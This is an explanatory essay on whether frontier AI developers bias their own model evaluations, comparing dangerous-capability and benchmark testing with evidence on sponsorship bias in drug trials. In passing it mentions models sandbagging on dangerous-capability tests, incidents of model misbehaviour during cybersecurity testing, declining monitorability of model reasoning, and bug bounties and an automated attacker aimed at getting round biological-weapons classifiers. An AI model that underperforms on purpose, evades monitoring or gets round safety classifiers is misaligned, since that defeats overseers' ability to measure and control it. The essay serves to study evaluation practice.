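# Which result a frontier AI developer prefers when it tests its own model

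## What AI developers test and who reads the results

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any current model can do. Its own staff test each model before release, and the company publishes many of the results. Customers use the results to choose between products. Governments and the company itself use them to judge whether the model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

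Medical studies that a product's maker pays for tend to favour that product more than other studies do, a tendency that researchers call sponsorship bias. The usual explanation starts from the company's preferred result, which is the test outcome that would serve its interests, whether or not it is the true one. A drug maker usually wants to find that its drug works and that the side effects are mild. An AI developer's preferred result is harder to name, because some of its tests measure how good a model is at things people will pay for, others measure how good it is at things that could kill people, and the tasks are often the same.

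### The two kinds of test

A marketable capability is a skill customers pay for, such as writing software or answering science questions. Developers mostly measure these skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule, so that anyone can compare models. SWE-bench, for example, scores a model on how many problem reports from real software projects it resolves.

A dangerous capability is a skill that could help cause large-scale harm, such as attacking computer networks or making pathogens. A high test score alone doesn't show that a model has one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a model as dangerous when it weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment well still doesn't supply the centrifuges an actor would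 need.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that developers set up, describes three ways to test whether a model could help an attacker in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The one that takes the fewest resources is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that testers have already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, testers can usually stop there. Otherwise, they can look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that experts think most would-be attackers lack (such as hands-on laboratory technique), and test whether the model supplies it. The third method, often called an uplift study, takes the most resources. Testers simulate a large part of the attack by giving novices a harmless version of the task, some with the model and some without, and measure how much better the first group does. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues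 (2026), in an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, want developers to pair such studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

The choice of method matters because two reasonable tests of biological danger can lead to different conclusions. CSIS reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial where 153 participants had to carry out the steps, researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing the whole sequence. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results can't be used to judge current ones.

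The two kinds of test also use some of the same benchmarks. For the low-effort comparison, the Forum listed SWE-bench as a measure of how well a model might act on its own, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a sign of broader knowledge. Both are ordinary benchmarks of the sort that developers put in advertisements. The Forum deliberately recommended tests that correlate strongly with general ability, so that testers can infer something about high-risk skills without testing each one exhaustively.

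### Elicitation, thresholds and system cards

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A model given one try and no tools may score poorly even if it would have done well with ten tries and a command line. In tests of dangerous capabilities, refusals can also lower the score. A model trained to decline hacking tasks gets no marks for the tasks it declines, even if it could do them. The Forum therefore tells testers to check whether a low score comes from a lack of skill, from refusals, or from the model deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

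Outside testers, which test models they did not build, face the same problem. They include the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two research groups, METR and Epoch AI. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested OpenAI's models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, on a practice network in which nobody had planted a way in. Both Astra models solved it. AISI warned that these results do not describe the models available to the public, which have safeguards on.

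What a developer does about a high danger score depends on its safety framework, a published policy that sets out thresholds and what follows when a model crosses one. A threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have their own versions. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, as OpenAI explained before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

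- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected real-world systems without human help
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Neither condition is a number. Somebody has to decide whether a set of scores amounts to "many" systems or a "novel" strategy.

The developer reports that decision in a system card, a document it publishes with the model that gives test results and the developer's conclusions from them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups danger tests by the threshold they relate to, with separate headings, for example, for High and Critical biological capability. It lists other tests under "additional informational assessments".

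### Claude Fable 5.2 and its two sets of scores

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. In the launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic wrote that before release the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and taken 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check each step.

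The company lists its main scores on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Here are some of them, next to the previous version's scores.

| Test | Skill | Version 5.2 | Version 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Writing software | 49.1% (Fable) | 32.4% (Fable) |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% (Fable) | 31.4% (Fable) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 74.6% (Fable) | 52.6% (Fable) |
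| CyScenarioBench | Cybersecurity | 76.3% (Mythos) | 61.7% (Mythos) |
| CVE Rediscovery | Cybersecurity | 89.6% (Mythos) | 78.3% (Mythos) |
| De novo binder design | Designing proteins | 85.1% (Mythos) | 79.1% (Mythos) |

Anthropic uses the table to claim that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences". The table includes at least one result where a competitor is ahead, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leading on AutomationBench at 53.9%. It lists cybersecurity scores alongside coding scores and treats higher scores as better for both. But the cybersecurity scores belong to Mythos, which most customers can't get, and Fable's safeguards often pass cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. According to a footnote, each company's score on CyScenarioBench comes from different tasks, so the 15-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is not a like-for-like comparison.

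Further down the same page, Anthropic also presents these skills as a risk. It says the model has safeguards because it is advanced enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry for people to misuse it in wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. The company had already described cybersecurity skills both ways in June. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it called Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity and warned that the same skills could cause serious damage without safeguards. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also has a section on cybersecurity, after those on office work and cleaner code.

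The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also supports a decision about whether a model has crossed Anthropic's thresholds. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the card (Mowshowitz, 2026), quotes its biology results at length. Anthropic had teams of experts write research reports with help from Mythos 5.2, and graders marked them. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. Of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic wrote that the model was poor at telling which ideas were new. The company concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the second of its biology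 thresholds.

An estimate that the same work would take 15 working days without the model would look good in a launch post, but the card treats it as evidence about risk, and Anthropic weighed it against the low feasibility marks. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed it. He disagreed with Anthropic about the Autonomy Threat Model 2 threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

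A system card sometimes reads like a launch post. In the system card for the previous version, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. In the same summary, it raised its estimate of the risk that the models' own misbehaviour could lead to catastrophe from very low to low, partly because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

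### Who reads the results

Customers are the most obvious readers. A business choosing a model to write its software compares coding scores and prices, and a low score can lose the sale. Some buyers also look at the danger results, because they have to answer for what they install. The research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk* (2026) came with advice to clients on how to discuss the Fable 5 launch with their boards. Security teams pay for the dangerous capability itself, because they need a model that can find holes in their own systems. In August 2026, many of them were frustrated by how often frontier models refused to help, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

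Investors and their analysts read scores for signs of who is ahead. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a market analysis published the day after the model's launch, Patience (2026) noted that Astra beat its rivals from Anthropic and Google on most of OpenAI's own comparisons. He also found in the system card a real decline in how easily anyone can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. High benchmark scores suggest future sales, but a high danger score is harder for investors to price because it can mean a product that is both more powerful and more restricted.

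Regulators and other public bodies read the danger results mainly to find out whether they need to act. A low score gives them little reason to, while a high one raises questions about safeguards and who has access. Some of this reading is now automated. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with no power to regulate developers, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) records the launch because of the model's hacking ability, although no harm had yet resulted. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD does not treat it as an official view. CSIS recommends that governments go further by having agencies that buy frontier models require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs.

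The last group of readers is the developer's own release decision-makers, who compare the danger results with the thresholds and decide whether to ship the model, ship it with restrictions or wait. A low score lets them go ahead as planned. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a forthcoming model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it delayed the release. When the model came out in September as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* that Astra met the threshold and described the stronger protections it had added. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* covered both the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and the block on using it to create exploits for ordinary readers.

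### Does the drug finding still apply?

An AI developer's preference looks more divided than a drug maker's, because it wants high scores on the skills it sells and, most people assume, low scores on the skills that frighten regulators. Any resulting distortion would show up as slant, the gap between the score a developer reports and the score an impartial tester would report. Slant is positive when the reported score is too high. Sponsorship bias in medicine gives a drug's benefits a positive slant. People disagree about how it would affect an AI model's danger scores, and there are three main answers.

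One answer is that developers want low danger scores, so the drug finding applies in reverse and the published figures for dangerous capabilities are too low. Another is that a high danger score helps the developer by advertising the model's power, so these figures are too high, as are those for marketable skills. The third is that the tests overlap too much for either preference to have much effect. On this view, if both kinds of score depend mostly on a common factor, a single underlying ability that statistically accounts for most differences between models across many tests, a developer will struggle to make the same model look excellent at programming but very poor at hacking.

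## What drug research found about sponsors and their preferred results

All three answers start from the drug finding, so it matters how strong that finding is and which parts of it are shaky. Researchers can't assign funders to drug trials at random, so they collect existing studies, sort them by who paid, and compare how often the results in each group favoured the product.

### How often sponsored studies favour the sponsor

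In 2017, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review that combined the results of 75 papers making this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which follow a fixed method to find and weigh all the research on a question.

Their main measure is the risk ratio, which is the share of industry-sponsored studies that had some outcome divided by the share of other studies that had it. A ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally common in both groups. If 50% of the other studies favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry-sponsored studies did. Each ratio has a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

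| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

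The efficacy figure, which concerns whether the product works, has the strongest support. Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence for it as moderate in quality, and its confidence interval is well above 1. The effect isn't enormous, though. Independent studies often favour the product too, and industry studies do so about a quarter more often.

The harms figure is inconclusive. The best estimate, 1.37, is higher than the one for efficacy, but the interval runs from industry studies reporting reassuring results on side effects about a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often. The estimate rests on four papers, and Lundh and colleagues graded that evidence as very low in quality. Their summary calls the harms results "similar", but the data can't rule out a nearly threefold difference. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*,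 an earlier version of the review, with 48 papers, suggested that industry studies were less likely to find harms. This gap matters for AI because a danger score is more like a drug's side effects than its benefits, and the Cochrane review is least informative about side effects.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias in industry studies comes from something that standard quality checklists don't pick up. Industry studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment.

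*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covers the 600 most cited trials from those years. Of the 409 with any industry funding, 364 (89%) concluded in favour of the sponsor's treatment. The share was 92% when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the cost with others.

These percentages are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. There is no comparison group of independent trials, since an independent trial has no sponsor's product to favour. A trial may also be cited often because the treatment worked, in which case a list of the most cited trials would include many successes whoever paid for them. Siena and colleagues wrote that their results don't necessarily prove industry bias.

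### How the sponsor's influence gets in

Some of this may be because companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in, which would do well under any funder. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials in the data, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was a sponsor than when the same drug faced the same competitors without its maker's money.

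Most of that gap came from publication bias, the tendency for studies with welcome results to be published more often than others. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Differences in dosage, trial length and the kinds of patients explained little. However, Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker competitors, so counts of favourable trials reflect both the quality of the drugs and bias.

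*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) describes how drug companies and their contractors design, run, analyse and write up most of the trials they pay for, even when the named authors are academics. They can compare their drug with a weak competitor, choose a convenient dose or keep the trial short, and they strongly influence how the article describes the outcome. An AI developer that tests its own model has much the same control.

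### Wanting high benefit and low harm

A drug maker usually measures benefits and side effects in the same trial patients and hopes for strong benefits and mild side effects, so it is not new for a tester to want a high result on one measure and a low result on another. Rival companies sometimes emphasize whichever of the two measures favors their own drug. ProMarket, an economics publication, gives the example of two antidepressants, sertraline and venlafaxine. In a trial that sertraline's maker sponsored, the drugs worked equally well, and the researchers preferred sertraline because it had fewer side effects. Venlafaxine's makers found that venlafaxine worked significantly better.

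Nieto and colleagues compared 275 studies funded by the drug's manufacturer with 229 that had no drug company funding in *Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (2007). Inhaled corticosteroids are steroid medicines that people breathe in, mainly for asthma. Of the manufacturer-funded studies, 34.5% found a statistically significant difference in side effects (one too large to attribute easily to chance), compared with 65.1% of the others, a ratio of 0.53 (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.64).

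Nieto and colleagues then adjusted for study design, and the difference between studies with and without manufacturer funding nearly vanished. The ratio rose to 0.94, with an interval of 0.77 to 1.15, meaning the two groups found side effects about equally often. The manufacturer-funded studies more often had features that make side effects harder to detect. These included the dose and the use of parallel groups, where each patient gets only one of the treatments, so researchers can't compare the same person on and off the drug.

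After adjusting for study design, company researchers got about the same results as everyone else, which is good evidence against widespread tampering with data. That doesn't clear the companies, because a sponsor has a say in the design, and a doctor who read only the manufacturer-funded studies would still have seen about half as many warnings. There may also be decent reasons for the designs. A company might test a low dose because it plans to sell that dose, or because it expects fewer side effects to show up, and we can't tell from the figures which reason applied.

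Other evidence on harms is mixed. Golder and Loke (2008), in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*, searched for every evaluation that compared side-effect data by funder and found only six that met their criteria. One was the corticosteroid study. Another covered 370 trials on many topics and found that industry trials reported side effects more completely than other trials. But analyses of two products found a smaller risk of harm in manufacturer-funded studies. These were post hoc subgroup analyses, chosen after researchers had seen the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. Golder and Loke judged that industry funding may not be a major threat to the raw side-effect data, and they were more worried about what authors wrote about the data.

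### Results and conclusions

A study, like a system card, has results and conclusions. The results are the numbers it produces, such as how many patients had a side effect. The conclusions are the authors' interpretation of those numbers, for example that the drug is safe.

Favourable results justify a favourable conclusion, so the useful comparisons hold the results fixed. Nieto and colleagues looked only at studies that had found a significant increase in side effects. Among those, authors with manufacturer funding were 3.68 times as likely to call the drug safe as authors without it (interval 2.14 to 6.33). Four of the six evaluations that Golder and Loke found showed the same tendency.

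The pattern also holds for overall recommendations. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* found that trials with for-profit funding had 5.3 times the odds of recommending the new drug as the treatment of choice, compared with trials funded by non-profit organisations. Neither the size of the drug's effect nor its side effects seemed to explain the difference. The confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 14.4, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

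Researchers who only summarise other people's trials show the same tendency. A separate Cochrane review compared systematic reviews whose authors had financial conflicts of interest with reviews whose authors had none. Two studies of the reviews' results found no evidence of a difference. In seven studies of their conclusions, reviews by authors with conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often (risk ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11).

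The figure of 0.83 in the table above means that conclusions agreed with the results somewhat less often in industry studies than in others. This makes sense, because a trial's plan limits what researchers can do with the numbers but leaves them mostly free to word the conclusions. But the bias does not seem limited to wording. Efficacy results are also more favourable in industry studies, and Oostrom's evidence suggests that many unfavourable results never appear. Side effects are the area with the strongest evidence of biased conclusions and the weakest evidence of biased numbers.

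### Sponsors who would like to find nothing

Some companies prefer studies that find no effect. A soft-drink maker, for example, mostly needs research that doesn't link its drink to illness. An AI developer that hopes for a low danger score is in the same position.

*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had funded the paper than when it had no industry funding. The clearest comparison involved the 35 studies in which researchers intervened rather than only observing people's habits. None of the 16 funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, while seven of the other 19 did. If funding made no difference,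 a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

There are few studies, and drinks companies may have chosen to fund questions where they expected favorable results. Still, the findings lean in the direction we would expect from sponsorship bias. This bias tends to push results toward what the sponsor prefers, including when the sponsor wants a low number.

Finding no harm is also easier than finding a large benefit. A trial that is too small or too short, or that uses too low a dose, will often miss a real harm without anyone falsifying anything. To make a weak drug look strong, a company has to do more, such as comparing it with a poor competitor or leaving failed trials unpublished. The design features in the corticosteroid studies made a real side effect less likely to show.

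### The statin studies in animals

Drug studies in people tend to report larger effects when industry funds them, but a review of animal studies found the opposite. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) covered 63 studies in which researchers gave animals, mostly rabbits and mice, a statin (a type of cholesterol-lowering drug) and then measured disease in their arteries.

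The studies measured different things, such as the area of fatty deposits or the thickness of an artery wall. To combine them, Krauth and colleagues converted every result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between treated and untreated animals divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the animals vary from one another. A value of −1 means that the treated animals had one standard deviation less disease, so a more negative number means a stronger drug effect.

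The overall effect across the 49 studies with usable data was −1.25. It was −0.73 in studies with some industry funding and −1.99 in studies with only non-industry funding, so statins looked almost three times as effective in the second group. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for blinding, partial randomisation and whether the study accounted for all the animals.

Industry-funded studies were more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, even though the effect sizes went the other way. Of the 19 with industry funding, 18 concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 without it. This difference is less certain than the gap in effect sizes, because the risk ratio was 1.26 with an interval of 0.99 to 1.60, which just includes 1.

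*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) covers 192 trials in people that compared a statin with another drug. According to Krauth and colleagues' summary, both results and conclusions were more likely to favour the sponsor's product.

Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company's preferred result changes as a drug moves towards the market. Before human trials, a company does better with a modest estimate of the drug's effect, because an inflated one could lead it to spend heavily on testing a drug that will fail. Once the drug is in human trials, the company prefers a high estimate, which helps win approval and sales. If this is right, predicting the direction of the bias requires knowing how the company would use the result, not just that it paid for the study.

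The evidence for this idea is thin. Only three of the 63 studies were funded solely by industry, and the other 16 in the industry group had mixed funding. Of the 47 studies that named a sponsor, 45 didn't report whether the sponsor played any part in the research. Some of the "industry" studies may have been ordinary academic projects with a small company grant.

The timing of the human trials also makes it harder to explain the low effect sizes as a way of saving money. Macleod (2014), in *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?*, a commentary on the paper, pointed out that most of the money for human trials of statins had already been spent. A company that has finished its trials no longer has a reason to want cautious animal results. Macleod thought the timing explained the enthusiastic conclusions, since by then the company wants all the evidence to support the drug.

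He preferred the explanation that industry does more careful animal research. Company laboratories often have stricter internal standards, and their scientists have had trouble repeating academic work. Those at Bayer found inconsistencies in 43 of 65 studies that they tried to replicate, and those at Amgen could confirm only six of 53 landmark papers. On this account, the company wants an accurate estimate before it risks its money, and an accurate estimate looks low next to inflated academic ones. The company would then have no slant, whereas Krauth and colleagues proposed a negative one, in which the company wants a low number. The statin data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true effect in these animals.

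The academics also preferred some results over others. In a follow-up, *Industry sponsorship and publication bias among animal studies*, Anglemyer, Krauth and Bero (2015) looked for signs that some statin studies were missing from the published record. One sign is a shortage of small studies with dull results compared with small studies with exciting ones. They found this mainly among the studies without industry funding. When they used a statistical method to fill in the studies that seemed to be missing, the non-industry effect shrank from −1.99 to −1.25 and the industry effect from −0.73 to −0.58, which reduced the gap between them by about half.

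Anglemyer and colleagues acknowledged that their method gives only a rough idea of how much missing studies might matter. They also cited a survey in which researchers at for-profit companies estimated that only about 10% of their animal research gets published, compared with 80% for researchers elsewhere. If so, the few industry studies in print may not represent industry research at all. Still, the follow-up shows a weakness in every comparison between industry and independent studies. Independent studies are a good baseline only if the people who run them have no preferred result, and a university scientist who needs a striking paper will prefer a striking result.

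The reversal hasn't held up well outside artery disease. The same follow-up covered 45 animal studies of statins and bone, and found no significant difference between industry and non-industry studies. In a different class of drug, the researchers found the usual pattern instead of the reversal.

### When benefit and harm come from the same mechanism

In most of the cases so far, a sponsor could make one result look better without making the other look worse. An antidepressant's effect on mood and its side effects are largely separate measurements, so a sponsor can make both look good in the same trial, but this is harder with some drugs.

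Anticoagulants are the clearest example. They interfere with blood clotting, which both prevents dangerous clots and causes bleeding. A higher dose prevents more clots but causes more bleeding, so a company can't simply choose a dose that makes the drug look both very powerful and very gentle. This is the closest match in medicine to the overlapping tests of AI models.

Even when a drug's benefits and harms share a mechanism, a trial can favor the drug on both, because it compares the drug with something else. Patients on warfarin, an older anticoagulant, need regular blood tests to keep the dose right, since too little puts them at risk of clots and too much puts them at risk of bleeding. A trial in which doctors managed warfarin badly would therefore make a new drug look better on both counts. The sponsor can also influence which bleeds count as serious and how much the article emphasizes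 them. So a shared mechanism limits what a company can do with its own drug's dose, but does much less to limit the choice of competitor or the wording of the conclusion.

Benefit and harm moved together in a study of diabetes drugs. Abdel‐Sattar, Krauth and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between risk of bias criteria, research outcomes, and study sponsorship*, analysed 112 animal studies of thiazolidinediones, which lower blood sugar by making the body respond better to insulin. The drugs do this largely by acting on fat tissue, which is partly why they also cause weight gain. The researchers measured benefit as the fall in blood sugar and harm as the weight gain, in the same standardised units as the statin study.

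Studies with only industry funding found a much larger benefit for blood sugar than studies with no industry money (−3.41 against −0.97), but also a much larger harm, weight gain (5.00 against 0.30). A sponsor that could set each number separately would have wanted the larger benefit without the larger harm. A higher dose, a breed of animal that responds strongly to the drug, or less random variation between animals could produce this pattern. Less variation makes every standardised effect look bigger, whether good or bad. But the industry figures come from only six studies for blood sugar and four for weight, and the interval for weight gain runs from 1.22 to 8.77.

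## The view that developers want low danger scores

On the first view, an AI developer regards a high danger score much as a drug maker regards a side effect. The developer would rather learn that its model is bad at making pathogens, so its published danger scores are biased downward, even if its coding scores are biased upward. The main argument for this view is that a high danger score triggers a series of expensive steps, and the company that pays for those steps also runs the tests.

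### What crossing a threshold costs

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model in one of two ways. It could show that the model was sufficiently far from the policy's thresholds, so that existing protections were enough. If the model had crossed a threshold, the company could put a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 in place and then assess the model again. The first route took less work because it needed only a low result.

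The other companies' frameworks are similar. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them during development too. Google DeepMind pairs each of its thresholds with measures against misuse and a recommended level of security against theft.

Safeguards take a lot of work. Many rely on classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic ran bug bounties from April to September 2026, paying outsiders to find ways round its biological weapons classifiers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also built an automated attacker meant to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people who take part in these programmes.

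Classifiers also block people with good reasons for asking. The security teams who complained in August about refusals were potential customers, and people who buy Fable 5.2 often get a weaker model's answer to a cybersecurity question. Sometimes the developer doesn't sell the model widely. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026, with no plan for a general release, because of the model's hacking skills.

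Developers may also want to avoid delays like that of GPT-6 Astra in August. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They have a reason to overstate the sacrifice, but a pause does give rivals time to catch up. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That month it also delayed the pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by six weeks.

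A model with dangerous skills is also worth stealing, so the developer has to guard it more tightly, even from its own staff. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how they vet employees, who has access to the strongest models, and how they log what those people do. These controls slow down the researchers who use the model.

Finally, a high danger score attracts regulators. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report regularly on the risks of using its models inside the company. But neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, as Delaney and colleagues point out. The company writes down which findings will cost it money, and the law holds it to what it wrote. A high score therefore costs a company more under a strict framework than under a vague one.

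Anthropic's policy has become less strict. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with safety goals and regular risk reports. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called flexibility the new policy's main design principle and complained that the change broke promises people had relied on. However, a high danger score restricts the company less under a more flexible policy, which should weaken its reason to avoid one.

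### Choices that can lower a score

The drawbacks of a high danger score matter more because the tests leave room for judgement. A developer decides how much elicitation to do, and stopping early can lower the score, much as a short drug trial can miss a side effect.

A developer can also end up with low scores just by checking high ones more carefully. Under the Frontier Model Forum's low-effort method, a model that scores below its predecessor usually needs no further testing, while a stronger one does. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it makes mistakes that lower a score less likely to be found than mistakes that raise it.

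Suppose a model sits exactly at a threshold, and a noisy test is equally likely to put it above or below. An honest team that ran the test once would declare a crossing half the time. Another team stops after a low result but repeats the test after a high one, and declares a crossing only if both results are high. If the errors in the two tests are independent, this team will declare a crossing a quarter of the time. A real team could avoid the problem by treating one high score as enough to declare a crossing.

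Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers' own evaluations are "scoped to confirm launch readiness rather than maximize failure discovery" and leave too little time for adversarial testing. They compare AI with aviation, drugs and financial auditing, where outsiders check what companies report about themselves. Their argument from incentives and these comparisons gives a reason to expect a bias toward low danger scores, but they don't measure one.

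A developer also chooses what to compare with the threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic judged in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model hadn't met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic declared that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two documents don't contradict each other, because the filing was about expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress. Still, Anthropic could release Mythos 5.2 as a model below the threshold.

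The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Developers may have good reasons to revise a threshold as testers learn more, but each revision can change the conclusion without changing any score.

Developers also have some control over what outsiders can publish. The research group METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

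### Limits on general ability

The argument so far covers only dangerous capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders made proposals that could also give developers a reason to want low scores for general ability.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI models that no developer would cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how far AI can exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

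Pachocki suggests perplexity as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model hasn't seen and note the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss when the logarithms are natural, as they usually are.

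Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model had to choose between 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1.

Developers have had good reason to measure loss accurately, because it helps them forecast how strong a model will be. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool. But under a shared limit, a company close to the limit would want its loss to come out high, because a worse prediction score would let it keep training. Krauth and colleagues suggested something similar about statins, that the result a company prefers may depend on how it plans to use the number.

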